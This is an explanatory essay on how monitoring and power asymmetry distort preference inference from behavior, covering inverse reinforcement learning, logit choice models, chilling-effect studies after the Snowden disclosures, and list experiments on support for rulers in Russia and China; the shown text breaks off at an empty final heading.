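# Inferring human preferences from behavior shaped by monitoring and power asymmetry

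## How preferences are inferred from behavior, and what an observer changes

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from their behavior or feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. Engineers use it because they often cannot write the goal down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods from economics and computer science, repeats a complaint by Paul Christiano and colleagues that no theory supplies the right score for training a robot to "clean a table or scramble an egg".

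Preferences can be inferred from behavior, but people often know or suspect that theirs is being recorded. An observer effect is a change in behavior caused by the belief that one is being watched or recorded. It matters most under power asymmetry, where one party sets consequences for another who cannot easily impose any in return. The weaker party may do what seems safe or likely to be rewarded, and a system that learns from the record may mistake this for what that person wants.

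The oldest method of inference is revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. A person who chooses one available option over another is assumed to prefer it. For example, if a shopper can have an apple or a pear for a dollar and takes the apple, we infer that the shopper prefers apples to pears in that choice. Much of the method's appeal was that nobody had to ask the shopper anything, but it requires both fruits to be available on the same terms. If the shopkeeper is also the shopper's employer and is known to be proud of the apples, choosing the pear could displease the employer, which the price doesn't reflect.

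Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to long sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a program finds the behavior with the highest total score by trial and error. The inverse method starts with the behavior and estimates the reward function that would make it sensible. For example, if a driver regularly takes a longer, flatter road, a program with a map can estimate how many extra minutes the driver will accept to avoid a hill. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application, Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Because the program estimates these trade-offs instead of merely copying past routes, it can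 plan a new route when a bridge closes.

In learning from human feedback, developers ask a person to read two answers that a chatbot gave to the same question and mark the better one. A program uses many of these marks to fit a scoring function that usually gives the marked answer the higher score, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The person is choosing between two options, as when choosing an apple over a pear, but always knows that a system will learn from the choice.

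### The noisy-choice model

People do not choose the same thing every time, so these methods need a rule that connects the value of an option to the chance that a person picks it. The usual rule is the logit model, which computer scientists call softmax. For two options A and B, with values u(A) and u(B), it is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

and with more options the chance of each is proportional to e raised to its value. One way to derive it is to suppose that every option carries, besides u, a random extra value that the person knows and the observer does not, such as a passing mood. The person always takes the option with the larger total. If the extras follow one particular distribution, the extreme value distribution, the choices look random from outside and have exactly the probabilities above. Rawat and Rust trace this derivation from Daniel McFadden's work of 1973 on single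 choices to inverse reinforcement learning, where Ziebart and colleagues reached the same formula by a different road. They looked for the most random behavior that still matched the averages in the data.

The formula can also be used to infer differences in value from choice frequencies. The logarithm of the odds, ln(P(A)/P(B)), equals u(A) − u(B), so choosing A 50% of the time implies a difference of 0, 73% a difference of 1, and 88% a difference of 2. The unit is the size of the random extras. The values themselves can't be recovered, because adding the same amount to both leaves every probability unchanged, but a preference for A over B depends only on their difference.

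The formula also makes a less visible but more harmful assumption, that people behave the same way no matter who is collecting the data or what they will do with it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this assumption explicit for the classic form of the method, which fits a person who acts "as if no robot exists". Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, found the same assumption in the design of recommendation systems, where designers treat a user's reaction to a video as a response to the video alone, not to the algorithm that served it.

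### Adding the observer

A small change to the model makes room for the observer. Suppose that the person picks the action a with the largest value of

u(a) + m·k(a)

plus the same random extras as before. Here u(a) is the person's own value for the action, m is the perceived chance of being observed, and k(a) is the consequence the person expects from the observer, negative for a penalty and positive for a reward. What counts is the person's belief about m and k, whether or not anyone is watching.

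*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, by Bénabou and Tirole, presents a similar economic model of good deeds. A person's payoff is a direct benefit plus a reputational one that grows with visibility. Visibility can stand for the probability that others observe the act, the number who hear of it, or how long a record lasts. The reputational payoff also depends on what onlookers infer from the act, and therefore on what everyone else is doing. Treating k as given, as here, is a simplification that suits an announced penalty better than it suits gossip.

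A worker must choose between attending a union meeting and staying at home. The worker values attending 1 unit more than staying at home and, under a logistic choice model, attends 73% of the time when nobody is watching. If the worker believes there is a 10% chance that a manager will find out, and that this would do 20 units of harm, the expected penalty is 2. The total advantage of attending is then 1 − 2 = −1, and attendance drops to 27%. A learner that ignores the manager would take the log odds of attending, −1, as the worker's preference and infer that the worker would rather stay at home. This estimate happens to have the right size but has the wrong sign, and an assistant that relied on it would stop showing the worker notices of meetings.

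More data of the same kind will not help. A million evenings under the same manager would fix the figure of 27% very precisely, and with it the sum of −1, but many pairs of numbers add up to −1. This is a failure of identification, the question whether the available data, with stated assumptions, could pin down the quantity sought even if the data were unlimited. The pairs do differ in what they imply for a worker who believes that nobody will find out:

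| Own advantage of attending | Expected consequence, m·k | Attendance when watched | Attendance when unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2 | 27% | 73% |
| −1 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| −3 | +2 | 27% | 5% |

The last row could be a worker who dislikes meetings but expects a favor from an organizer who takes attendance. A researcher can tell the rows apart by using a baseline condition, in which the observation or pressure under study is absent or weaker. If the worker attends 73% of the time when they feel unwatched, then u is 1 in favor of attending. Since the sum under observation is −1, the observer's term is −2. This recovers both terms of the sum but not m and k separately, because a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 has the same effect as a certain loss of 2.

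The subtraction is accurate only if people in the baseline condition believe they are unwatched. Suppose the worker has been promised secrecy but half believes it, and still expects a penalty of 1. Attendance in the unwatched condition is then 50%, and the learner infers that the worker has no preference. This corrects the estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. Differences in noise are a milder problem. If people choose more carefully when watched, the size of the estimate changes, but a change in noise alone cannot turn a majority for A into a majority for B.

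The subtraction also requires u to be the same in both conditions, and real changes in privacy seldom change only privacy. Bénabou and Tirole cite Patricia Funk's study of postal voting in Switzerland, which made voting easier but also kept neighbors from seeing who had voted. Total turnout did not rise, and in small communes it fell. Easier voting should have raised turnout, so the fall suggests that the loss of visibility had a larger effect in the opposite direction. The size of that effect cannot be estimated from the turnout figures, because the effort of voting and its visibility changed together.

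A learner could correct for the effect of a penalty on behavior if it knew the penalty's size. *Image versus Information* (Ali and Bénabou, 2020) explains why the size is usually unknown, at least where the pressure is social. In its model, an authority decides how visible people's contributions to a public good are to the community, then uses total contributions to learn how much people value that good. Visibility makes people contribute more, but it also makes the total less informative, because the force of shame and praise varies in ways the authority cannot predict. A high total may reflect strong values or strong social pressure.

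A very large penalty makes preferences hard to infer even when the learner knows its exact size. With a penalty of 10, a worker whose own advantage for attending is +1 attends about once in 8,000 evenings, and a worker whose own advantage is −1 about once in 60,000. These rates differ, but in a factory of a few hundred people, both kinds of worker would appear to stay home every evening. Economists call this pooling, meaning that people with different preferences behave alike, so an observer cannot distinguish them by their behavior.

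The sum is enough to forecast attendance while the manager stays in place. Rawat and Rust illustrate the general problem with a deliberately silly estimator, which sets the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of how often people take it. It fits the observed behavior perfectly, but its predictions can fail as soon as the environment changes. An AI system that acts on a person's behalf needs u by itself, because it will often choose for the person in situations where the manager has no say.

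### Fear, hope and the wish to teach

Three different motives can stand behind the term m·k, and they distort the evidence in different ways.

People who fear punishment tend to avoid whatever they think the observer dislikes. They hold back from lawful behavior when they fear what an observer might do with a record of it (a chilling effect), and they publicly express preferences that differ from their private ones when they feel pressured (preference falsification). A learner that belongs to the feared party and takes this behavior at face value will tend to infer that people agree with that party.

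People who hope for better treatment tend to do whatever they think the observer rewards. A borrower may open an extra account, for example, because they have heard that a lender's program favors applicants who do. Such cases are the subject of strategic classification, the study of prediction rules applied to people who can, with some effort or expense, change their data to get a better decision. The borrower wants a loan and would be content for the lender to be misinformed if that secured it.

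The wish to teach is different, because a teacher wants the system to end up with a correct picture. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values each paperclip at 0.52 and each staple at 0.48. Acting as if alone, the person makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that has no prior leaning and assumes the person acted as if alone infers a fairly strong taste for paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the same robot infers indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 at first and gains 3.2 from the robot's choice. The person therefore has good reason not to act as if alone, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers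 to expect users to behave this way.

Teaching works best when the learner knows it is being taught. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger games of this kind and found that the human player teaches and the robot interprets the actions as teaching, which leaves the human better off. Real teachers may misunderstand how their pupil learns. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) describes earlier work in which people trained reinforcement learning agents as though the agents understood what a reward was meant to communicate, when the agents were only adding up rewards.

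Power asymmetry gives the weaker party more to fear and hope for, because the stronger party can make k large. When k is large, even very light surveillance can affect behavior, since a one in a hundred chance of losing 200 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 2. The stronger party also loses little by breaking a promise of secrecy, so the weaker party has reason to doubt it. This makes it hard to create the baseline condition that would correct the estimate. Teaching does not require a power imbalance. In the games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot's payoff is the human's own reward, so the human has no reason to fear a robot that learns their preferences accurately. But someone who depends on the learner's owner may have much to fear from accurate learning, and may prefer not to teach at all.

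### Goals and ways of choosing

The argument so far assumes that people tend to choose what they value, with some noise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that a learner that does not assume this can infer very little about people's preferences from their behavior.

A person can be modeled as a reward function, which holds the goals, and a "planner", which turns goals into actions and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The learner sees only the actions. Even if it knows what the person would do in every possible situation, any reward function fits that behavior, given a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the goals and always output the behavior in question. Observing the person in more environments does not help, because the learner already knows the behavior in all of them.

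Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, the usual scientific way to choose among many, also fails to identify a person's preferences. His behavior can be explained by supposing that he wants nothing and acts by rote, or that his only goal is to do, at each moment, exactly what he does. A short program can build either account from the behavior itself, so both are about as simple as any account can be. Worse, for a sensible account in which the person pursues certain goals competently, there is an almost equally simple one in which he pursues the opposite goals and gets everything backwards. Their proofs depend on a reasonable choice of programming language for measuring simplicity. They also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, since a full description of human biases would need so much detail.

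In their poker example, the same action fits two opposite goals. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want to win the money and have concluded that Bob's cards are probably worse. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person who behaves one way in ordinary conditions and another way after an outside party has interfered. The person may be rational throughout and want different things in the two conditions, or may want the same things throughout, with the interference overriding them in one condition. Both accounts fit all the behavior. In the union meeting example, then, the 73% and the 27% do not by themselves establish that the manager suppressed a wish to attend. That conclusion depends on assuming that u stayed the same, which is plausible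 for a threatened worker. That assumption is less plausible for a person who gives to charity only in company, where people can reasonably disagree about whether the audience distorts the person's values or helps the person live up to them.

To make the task possible, Armstrong and Mindermann propose building a minimal set of "normative assumptions" into the learner, meaning assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. People must already share some of these, since they judge one another's wishes all the time and often agree. The logit model is a strong assumption of this kind, because it rules out a person who consistently chooses what they want least. Weaker assumptions are sometimes enough. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the person improves with experience, in one of two precise senses, and not that they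 already choose well. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

Given such an assumption, observers can learn a great deal from experiments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to recover a reward function, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, studied a case closer to surveillance, in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds to it by the logit rule. Their practical example is a ranger patrol and a poacher. They proved that in some games, the first player cannot plan well using data from a single fixed policy, however much data it collects. If it varies the policy and chooses informative variations, the shortfall in its planning shrinks roughly in proportion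 to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

The two replies to Armstrong and Mindermann therefore amount to one, because varying the conditions narrows the possibilities only for a learner that has already assumed something about how people choose. Without that assumption, every reward function still fits the enlarged record. The patrol model assumes that the poacher responds each day to that day's patrol alone. A poacher who realized that the rangers were experimenting to correct their estimates might keep away from the best site until the trial was over, and the rangers would then draw the wrong conclusion.

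## Internet users who believe they are being watched

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked. The documents revealed that the agency had been collecting internet traffic on an enormous scale for years, so the news changed people's beliefs about surveillance much more than it changed the surveillance itself. In the model above, m, the perceived chance of being observed, went up for millions of people in the same month, and researchers could compare what those people read and searched for before and after.

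Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, made this comparison for Wikipedia. The US Department of Homeland Security monitors social media with a list of keywords. Penney took the terrorism section of that list, which includes "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and tracked views of the 48 matching English articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles received 81 million views. Penney also asked 415 online raters how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which suggests some unease but no great alarm.

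The method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views in month t = b0 + b1·t + b2·after + b3·(months since June 2013) + error

Here "after" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. The coefficient b2 measures a sudden jump or drop at that point, and b3 measures a change in the slope. Average views fell from 2.78 million a month to 2.25 million, but that comparison alone does not separate a sudden drop from any trend already under way.

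Penney estimated a sudden drop of 995,000 views, about a third of the total for May. Two wars in Gaza distorted this figure. The article on Hamas drew 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month, and had a similar spike in November 2012. Without that article, the drop was just under 25 percent, and views went from rising by 41,000 a month to falling by 26,000 a month. This change in trend is significant only when the Hamas article is excluded, so the evidence for an immediate drop is stronger than the evidence for a lasting decline.

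Something else may have contributed to the drop. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 percent at the same break. Penney subtracts this and gets a drop of 10 points, which assumes that whatever reduced views of the rest of Wikipedia reduced reading about terrorism equally. A news event could make that assumption wrong. For instance, the bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism that spring, in which case part of the June drop would be a return to normal.

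Penney therefore added a comparison group of 25 articles about security agencies and related subjects, which should attract similar readers but worry them less. Views of these articles did not fall significantly. When Penney removed two articles with extreme monthly view counts, views of the remaining 23 did fall, by about a fifth. That fall disappeared after a correction for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighboring months to resemble each other, but the drop of about a quarter in views of the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles remained. The contrast between the groups is evidence of a chilling effect, but it depends on a correction applied to only 32 monthly figures.

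In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) used Google Trends, an index of how popular a search term is, to study 282 terms in eleven countries, and asked independent raters how sensitive each term was. A general fall in internet use would affect all the terms, whereas fear of surveillance should affect mainly the sensitive ones. By 2017 the study covered 41 countries and 523,340 observations, according to the literature review in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026). The study found significant falls in searches both for terms that might interest a government and for terms that were personally embarrassing.

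The effect was small, about 5 percent according to Penney, who cites a 2015 version of the study. Some people had read the first version as proof that Americans no longer searched for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called that "a wild exaggeration" of a slight decrease, which was then visible only in the United States. A news event that specifically affected sensitive terms could still explain such a result, but finding the effect again at another date makes coincidence less likely. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney describes finding a similar chill with Danielle Citron in Google and Wikipedia data after the US Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022.

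A program that recommended articles from these records, and ignored the disclosures, would have inferred that readers had become less interested in terrorism. Under the logit rule, if each reader's chance of opening an article is small, a 25 percent fall in views lowers the article's apparent value by about 0.29, and a 5 percent fall lowers it by about 0.05. For comparison, the manager's threat in the union example was worth 2. These figures are averages, so the same 25 percent fall could mean that every reader opened a quarter fewer articles or that a quarter of the readers stopped altogether. In the second case, the program would lose all its evidence about a particular group of people.

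Some readers may have gone elsewhere. Festic and colleagues list a study by Rosso and colleagues, which found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose sharply from June 2013. People who switched were as curious as before, but Google no longer had a record of their searches.

### Random reminders of surveillance

An experiment can avoid the problem of coinciding events by randomizing who is reminded of surveillance and when. Festic and colleagues did this with 827 German-speaking Swiss internet users, who believed they were in a study of news consumption. Over six weeks in 2023, each person received up to 19 prompts, each a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject. Each time, there was a 70 percent chance that both would mention data surveillance. For example, the ordinary article on abortion reported a new ban in some US states,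 while the surveillance version reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps for fear of how the data might be used.

After a surveillance version, participants' comfort with sharing an opinion on the subject fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for more information fell by 13 percent, and the odds for disclosing a personal fact fell by 23 percent. These estimates compare each person's answers with their own answers at other prompts. The effects varied from person to person, and a few people became more comfortable, perhaps out of defiance.

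The reminders raised the average sense of being watched only from 3.69 to 3.77 out of 5, less than comfort with sharing opinions fell. The articles may therefore have worked partly by describing a concrete harm, such as a prosecutor reading a health app, and only partly by making people feel watched.

Participants who happened to receive more surveillance versions over the six weeks were significantly less comfortable on only one of the three measures, searching. Festic and colleagues infer that chilling is mainly a passing reaction to a situation. Their design was poorly suited to detecting a cumulative effect, though, because the 70 percent rule gave most people between 11 and 15 surveillance versions and left almost nobody with few. For sharing opinions, the estimated difference between constant exposure and none was 0.42 points, larger than the effect within individuals but too uncertain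 to rule out zero. The experiment leaves open whether the effects of repeated reminders add up.

The study also measured comfort, whereas a learner observes behavior. Participants said how comfortable they would feel posting an opinion, but nobody had to post one. The search and disclosure measures came closer to behavior. In the first, people who said they were comfortable searching also had to paste in a link they had found. In the second, participants could answer a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, or say that they were not comfortable answering it online. Someone who feels uneasy may post anyway, in which case a system that learns from posts loses no data, while someone who gave up posting years ago may feel no discomfort. The 0.17 fall in comfort doesn't show how many posts are missing or what they would have contained, and a learner would need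 to know both to correct its estimates.

In focus groups, some of the 33 participants said that they held back less in the study than in daily life because they trusted the university. If people can judge their own restraint, the experiment would underestimate how much they hold back in daily life.

The problem seems to extend to communication that people care about. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) reports a survey of 898 people who had taken part in the same experiment. Those who noticed surveillance more often, or expected more harm from communicating online, reported more self-inhibition. These links were no weaker among people who felt a strong need to communicate or thought that others expected it of them. The additive model in the previous section predicts roughly this, because a stronger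 wish to speak makes speaking more likely without reducing the penalty. However, the survey was conducted at only one point in time, and its question about self-inhibition began with the statement that surveillance deters some users, which may have encouraged people to report that it deterred them too.

People in Kazakhstan have more reason than Swiss residents to fear the state for answering a question honestly. In 2019 the Kazakh government made people install a certificate that could decrypt their internet traffic, and in January 2022 hundreds died when the authorities put down mass protests. In November 2023, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people there online for *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*. Karpa randomly assigned them to read a reminder that the government might have access to information on their online activity, an assurance that encryption kept their answers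 confidential, or neither. The survey then asked whether protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine were justified. It also included a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week as a check.

Of the people who received neither message, 29 to 32 percent declined to answer each sensitive question. The reminder raised this by 3.3 percentage points on average, mostly because of the question about protest, and had no effect on the question about working hours. The increase was 6.1 points among people who followed some foreign media and 0.9 among the rest. Karpa attributes this difference to better-informed people knowing which subjects are dangerous. But those who followed only domestic media declined more often to begin with, so their rate may have had less room to rise, and Karpa acknowledges that the design cannot separate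 the two explanations. Higher education, another sign of being informed, made no clear difference. The assurance of privacy had no detectable effect on anyone's willingness to answer.

### Studies that found little or nothing

Threats do not always silence people, and the literature table in Festic and colleagues includes several weak or null results. Maaß and colleagues examined more than seven million comments on ten German Facebook pages before and after a law against online hate speech took effect. Slightly more comments per post were deleted for two months, but the number and tone of comments showed no other sign of self-censorship. Stubenvoll and Binder taught Austrian students about data collection and found no significant effect on the students' behavior. Their study had 500 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Switzerland.

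The Hong Kong result is the hardest for a learner to handle. Mak and colleagues surveyed 504 people before and after the national security law of 2020 and found no direct chilling effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more than others did, but their fear led them to guard their privacy more carefully, and they became more politically active. A learner might conclude from the Wikipedia study that frightened people go quiet, and so give extra weight to the dissent it still sees. In Hong Kong, it would have overestimated opposition to the government, because the frightened people were still speaking.

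### Fear of punishment or conformity

Lawyers have traditionally explained chilling effects by deterrence. A person learns of a law or surveillance program, weighs the possible punishment against the value of speaking, and decides to keep quiet. The term m·k describes this calculation, and formal models of dissent and self-censorship elaborate it. Penney's 2025 book, also called *Chilling Effects*, rejects deterrence as the general explanation. According to Chen's summary in *Book review* (2026), Penney argues that people seldom know the law well enough to make the calculation and don't consistently choose as it assumes. Penney proposes instead that people under observation tend to conform to a group's norms, often without noticing. Chen gives the example of a crowded bus stop where people queue even though no sign or rule tells them to.

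The two theories make different predictions. If people fear punishment, they should react more when it is more likely or more severe, and relax when someone they trust shows them there is no penalty. They should avoid whatever the punisher dislikes, regardless of what their friends think. Conformity should appear even where nobody has threatened a penalty, and especially where people are unsure what others expect. It should also push people toward the norm of the group they identify with, so that they say things they do not believe as well as keep quiet about some of their real views. In the interview with Hendrix, Penney adds that a threat has more effect when it is aimed at a particular person and comes from someone powerful. Fear of punishment also predicts this, so the effect does not show which theory is right.

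The evidence is mixed on whether people who feel watched online hold back out of fear of punishment or to conform. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and Penney saw no particular reason for readers to expect trouble over it, so the drop in views is hard to explain as a calculation of risk unless readers imagined a very large penalty. The Kazakh results fit deterrence better, if Karpa is right that the people who reacted most were those who best understood the danger. Two surveys in the table of Festic and colleagues point in opposite directions. Hampton and colleagues found that Americans were less willing to discuss the Snowden disclosures when they thought they held the minority opinion, which is consistent with conformity. Oz and Yanik found that Turkish users of X who felt more watched were less willing to speak, but that it made no difference whether they thought the majority agreed with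 them. Perhaps fear matters more than conformity where the state punishes speech, and less where it mostly does not.

A better test would have the same observer monitor two groups with opposite norms. If monitoring works through deterrence, both groups should move toward what the observer prefers, but if it works through conformity, they should move apart.

How to correct the data depends on whether people fear a particular observer or are conforming to a group. Data from a place the observer cannot see should reveal what fearful people want, but people who are conforming may behave the same way there because they have internalized the group's expectations. A system that shows people what is popular could even strengthen the norm while it is being used to learn their preferences.

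### Who is missing from the data

When answers are missing, the simplest remedy is to drop them and use the rest. This is safe only if the people who declined have the same opinions as those who answered. Karpa's results for the question on Ukraine show how it can go wrong:

| Was Russia's invasion justified? | No message | Surveillance reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Not justified | 43.3% | 39.2% |
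| Preferred not to answer | 31.6% | 34.8% |
| Justified, as a share of those who answered | 36.7% | 39.9% |

A learner that dropped the missing answers would conclude that a sentence about surveillance had raised support for the invasion by three points. A difference of this size could be due to chance, but the same error would occur in a much larger sample if opponents of the war were more likely than supporters not to answer.

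Random reminders also offer a partial correction. On the question about protest, the reminder reduced "justified" answers by 2.5 points and "not justified" answers by 1.4. If nobody switched between answers, about 64 percent of the people the reminder silenced thought protest was justified, compared with 45 percent of those who answered without a reminder. Both reductions have a margin of error of about three points, so the 64 percent is very rough. With more respondents, a researcher could use this method to learn what newly silent people think.

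It would still reveal nothing about the 29 percent who declined to answer the protest question even without a reminder. A learner that assumes nothing about their views can conclude only that between 32 and 61 percent of all respondents think protest is justified. It could narrow that range by following the usual survey practice of assuming that people who don't answer think like others of the same age, sex and region. But this will not help if people declined to answer because of their views.

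After adjusting for other differences between people, Karpa's foreign-media consumers declined to answer 12 points less often than everyone else. A reminder silenced them more easily than any other group, though even then they were not the most silent. In quiet times, a learner would get many of its answers from them. After a crackdown or a data scandal, more of these people, who are best able to judge the official line, would stop answering. The remaining answers would come increasingly from people who follow only domestic media, so public opinion would seem to have moved toward the official line.

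In Kazakhstan, a promise of privacy, the natural way to create a baseline condition, did not work. Karpa suggests that people may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, or that the assurance was too similar to the ordinary survey instructions to make an impression. Respondents may also have disbelieved it, understandably, since their government had already tried to decrypt their traffic. The explanation matters greatly to the learner, because people who disbelieved the promise may still be hiding opinions they are afraid to give, while many who believed it and still declined to answer may simply have had no opinion. Indirect questioning avoids some of this uncertainty because it combines answers so that even the interviewer cannot tell what any one person thinks, and people can see this for themselves without trusting a promise.

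## Surveys about rulers in China and Russia

Many of Karpa's respondents in Kazakhstan declined to answer, and a researcher can at least count refusals. But a frightened person can also give the answer the government wants to hear, and a learner cannot exclude that answer because it looks the same as a sincere one.

The economist Timur Kuran named this behavior preference falsification and built a theory of it. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* (2025) quotes the definitions from Kuran's 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. A private preference is what a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference is what the person conveys to others. The pressure need not come from a state. Econlib also describes interviews with 1,452 students at two American universities, 88 percent of whom said they had pretended to be more progressive than they were to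 succeed socially or academically. The students were asked whether they had ever done so, so a single instance was enough for a yes.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, turned the idea into a model. Each person publicly backs either the government or the opposition, and picks the side that offers the larger sum of two things:

reputation + integrity

Reputation covers the rewards and punishments for taking a public stand. Integrity is the satisfaction of saying what one thinks, and it shrinks as the public position moves away from the private one. The model leaves out the hope of changing the government, because one ordinary person's statement has almost no effect on who rules. Integrity corresponds to u in the additive model, and reputation to m·k. But Kuran lets reputation vary, so that the reward for backing a side grows with the share of people who already back it, since supporters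 give one another company, help and a sense of importance.

Each person's concealment therefore adds to the pressure on everyone else. When a woman who dislikes the ruler praises him in public, her neighbors gain a little more by praising him too and would be a little more isolated if they dissented, so they have more reason to conceal their own dislike. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, compares this to pollution, another harm that people do to others without compensating them.

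In a hypothetical town of ten people, everyone dislikes the mayor, some more than others. The angriest two will each speak out if one other person already has. The third needs two others, the fourth needs three, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs nine. Nobody goes first, so a survey finds unanimous support, just as it would in a town that loved its mayor. A week later, one of the angriest two loses a job and speaks out anyway. The other joins, which is enough for the third person, and soon all ten are protesting.

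Kuran's main historical case is Iran. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah's position to be very secure, and sixteen months later he went into exile. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. The theory explains why such surprises happen, but it is hard to test, because anyone can choose thresholds that fit after a government has fallen. It also makes forecasts less reliable than in the union example, where attendance stayed predictable for as long as the manager did. In Kuran's town the pressure itself depends on what people say, so the forecast can fail overnight with the same mayor in office.

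### The list experiment

A survey researcher who suspects that people are falsifying their answers can use a method that hides each person's answer. The most common is the list experiment, also called the item count technique, which Miller introduced in 1984. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used it in early 2015, when Vladimir Putin's approval rating was above 85 percent (*Is Putin's popularity real?*, 2017).

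In January of that year, the Levada Center, a Russian polling firm, interviewed about 1,600 people for them and divided the sample at random into two groups. People in the first group saw the names of three politicians, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, and said how many of the three they supported, but not which. People in the second group saw the same three names plus Putin's and did the same. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second supported 1.92. Because chance alone decided who saw which list, the two groups should like the first three politicians equally well, and the difference must come from Putin:

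1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, or 81 percent support

When the interviewers asked directly, 86 percent said they supported him. Frye and colleagues concluded that his popularity was largely real, because the five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

A person who answers "two" might mean Putin and Zyuganov, or Zyuganov and Mironov, and the interviewer cannot tell which. This protection makes the estimate less precise, because each answer also includes opinions about three other people. The 95 percent confidence interval was 70 to 91 percent for the list and 85 to 88 percent for the direct question.

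*List Experiments* (Imai 2012) gives three conditions for the subtraction to be valid. The assignment to groups must be random, the extra item must not change how people answer about the others, and people must count the extra item truthfully. Researchers control the first condition, but the other two depend on the respondents, and most problems with list experiments arise when one of those two fails.

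### China and the war in Ukraine

Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, count Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) among the researchers who found that falsification inflates support for the Chinese government. Carter, Carter and Schick surveyed about 2,000 people in China online in June 2020 and another 2,000 in November. In June, 94 percent of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, compared with between 65 and 70 percent in a list experiment. Agreement that the government worked for the people was 91 percent when asked directly and about 65 percent by list, and agreement that China's system of government was best was 86 percent when asked directly and just over 50 percent by list.

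Careless answers could explain some of this gap. Someone who picks a number at random averages 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four, so random answers pull every estimate toward 50 percent. But about six in ten respondents would have to answer at random to bring 94 percent down to 67, and the analysis excluded the fastest and slowest tenths of respondents.

Carter, Carter and Schick regard even the list figures as upper limits on actual support. They note that measured support was highest for the statement that named Xi and lowest for the vaguest one, and suggest that some people still feared surveillance when they gave a number. The same pattern would also appear if people liked Xi better than the system.

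The gap was smaller for the war in Ukraine. In *Solid support or secret dissent?*, Chapkovski and Schaub (2022) surveyed 3,000 Russians online and found that 71 percent supported the war when asked directly, compared with 61 percent in a list experiment. In an earlier round, on April 4, 2022, the figures were 68 and 53 percent. They split that earlier sample by willingness to take risks. Support among cautious people was 66 percent when asked directly and 46 percent in the list experiment, while the method made little difference among the bolder half, as one would expect if fear explained the gap.

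Of the people who got most of their news from television, 87 percent supported the war when asked directly, but in the list experiment their support was about the same as everyone else's. Chapkovski and Schaub infer that some viewers were conforming to what they took to be the proper opinion. Kuran's reputation term covers both motives, so neither result counts against the theory. The respondents were online workers who were younger, more urban and better educated than Russians in general, so the levels of support are less reliable than the differences between direct questions and the list experiment.

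### The Castro test

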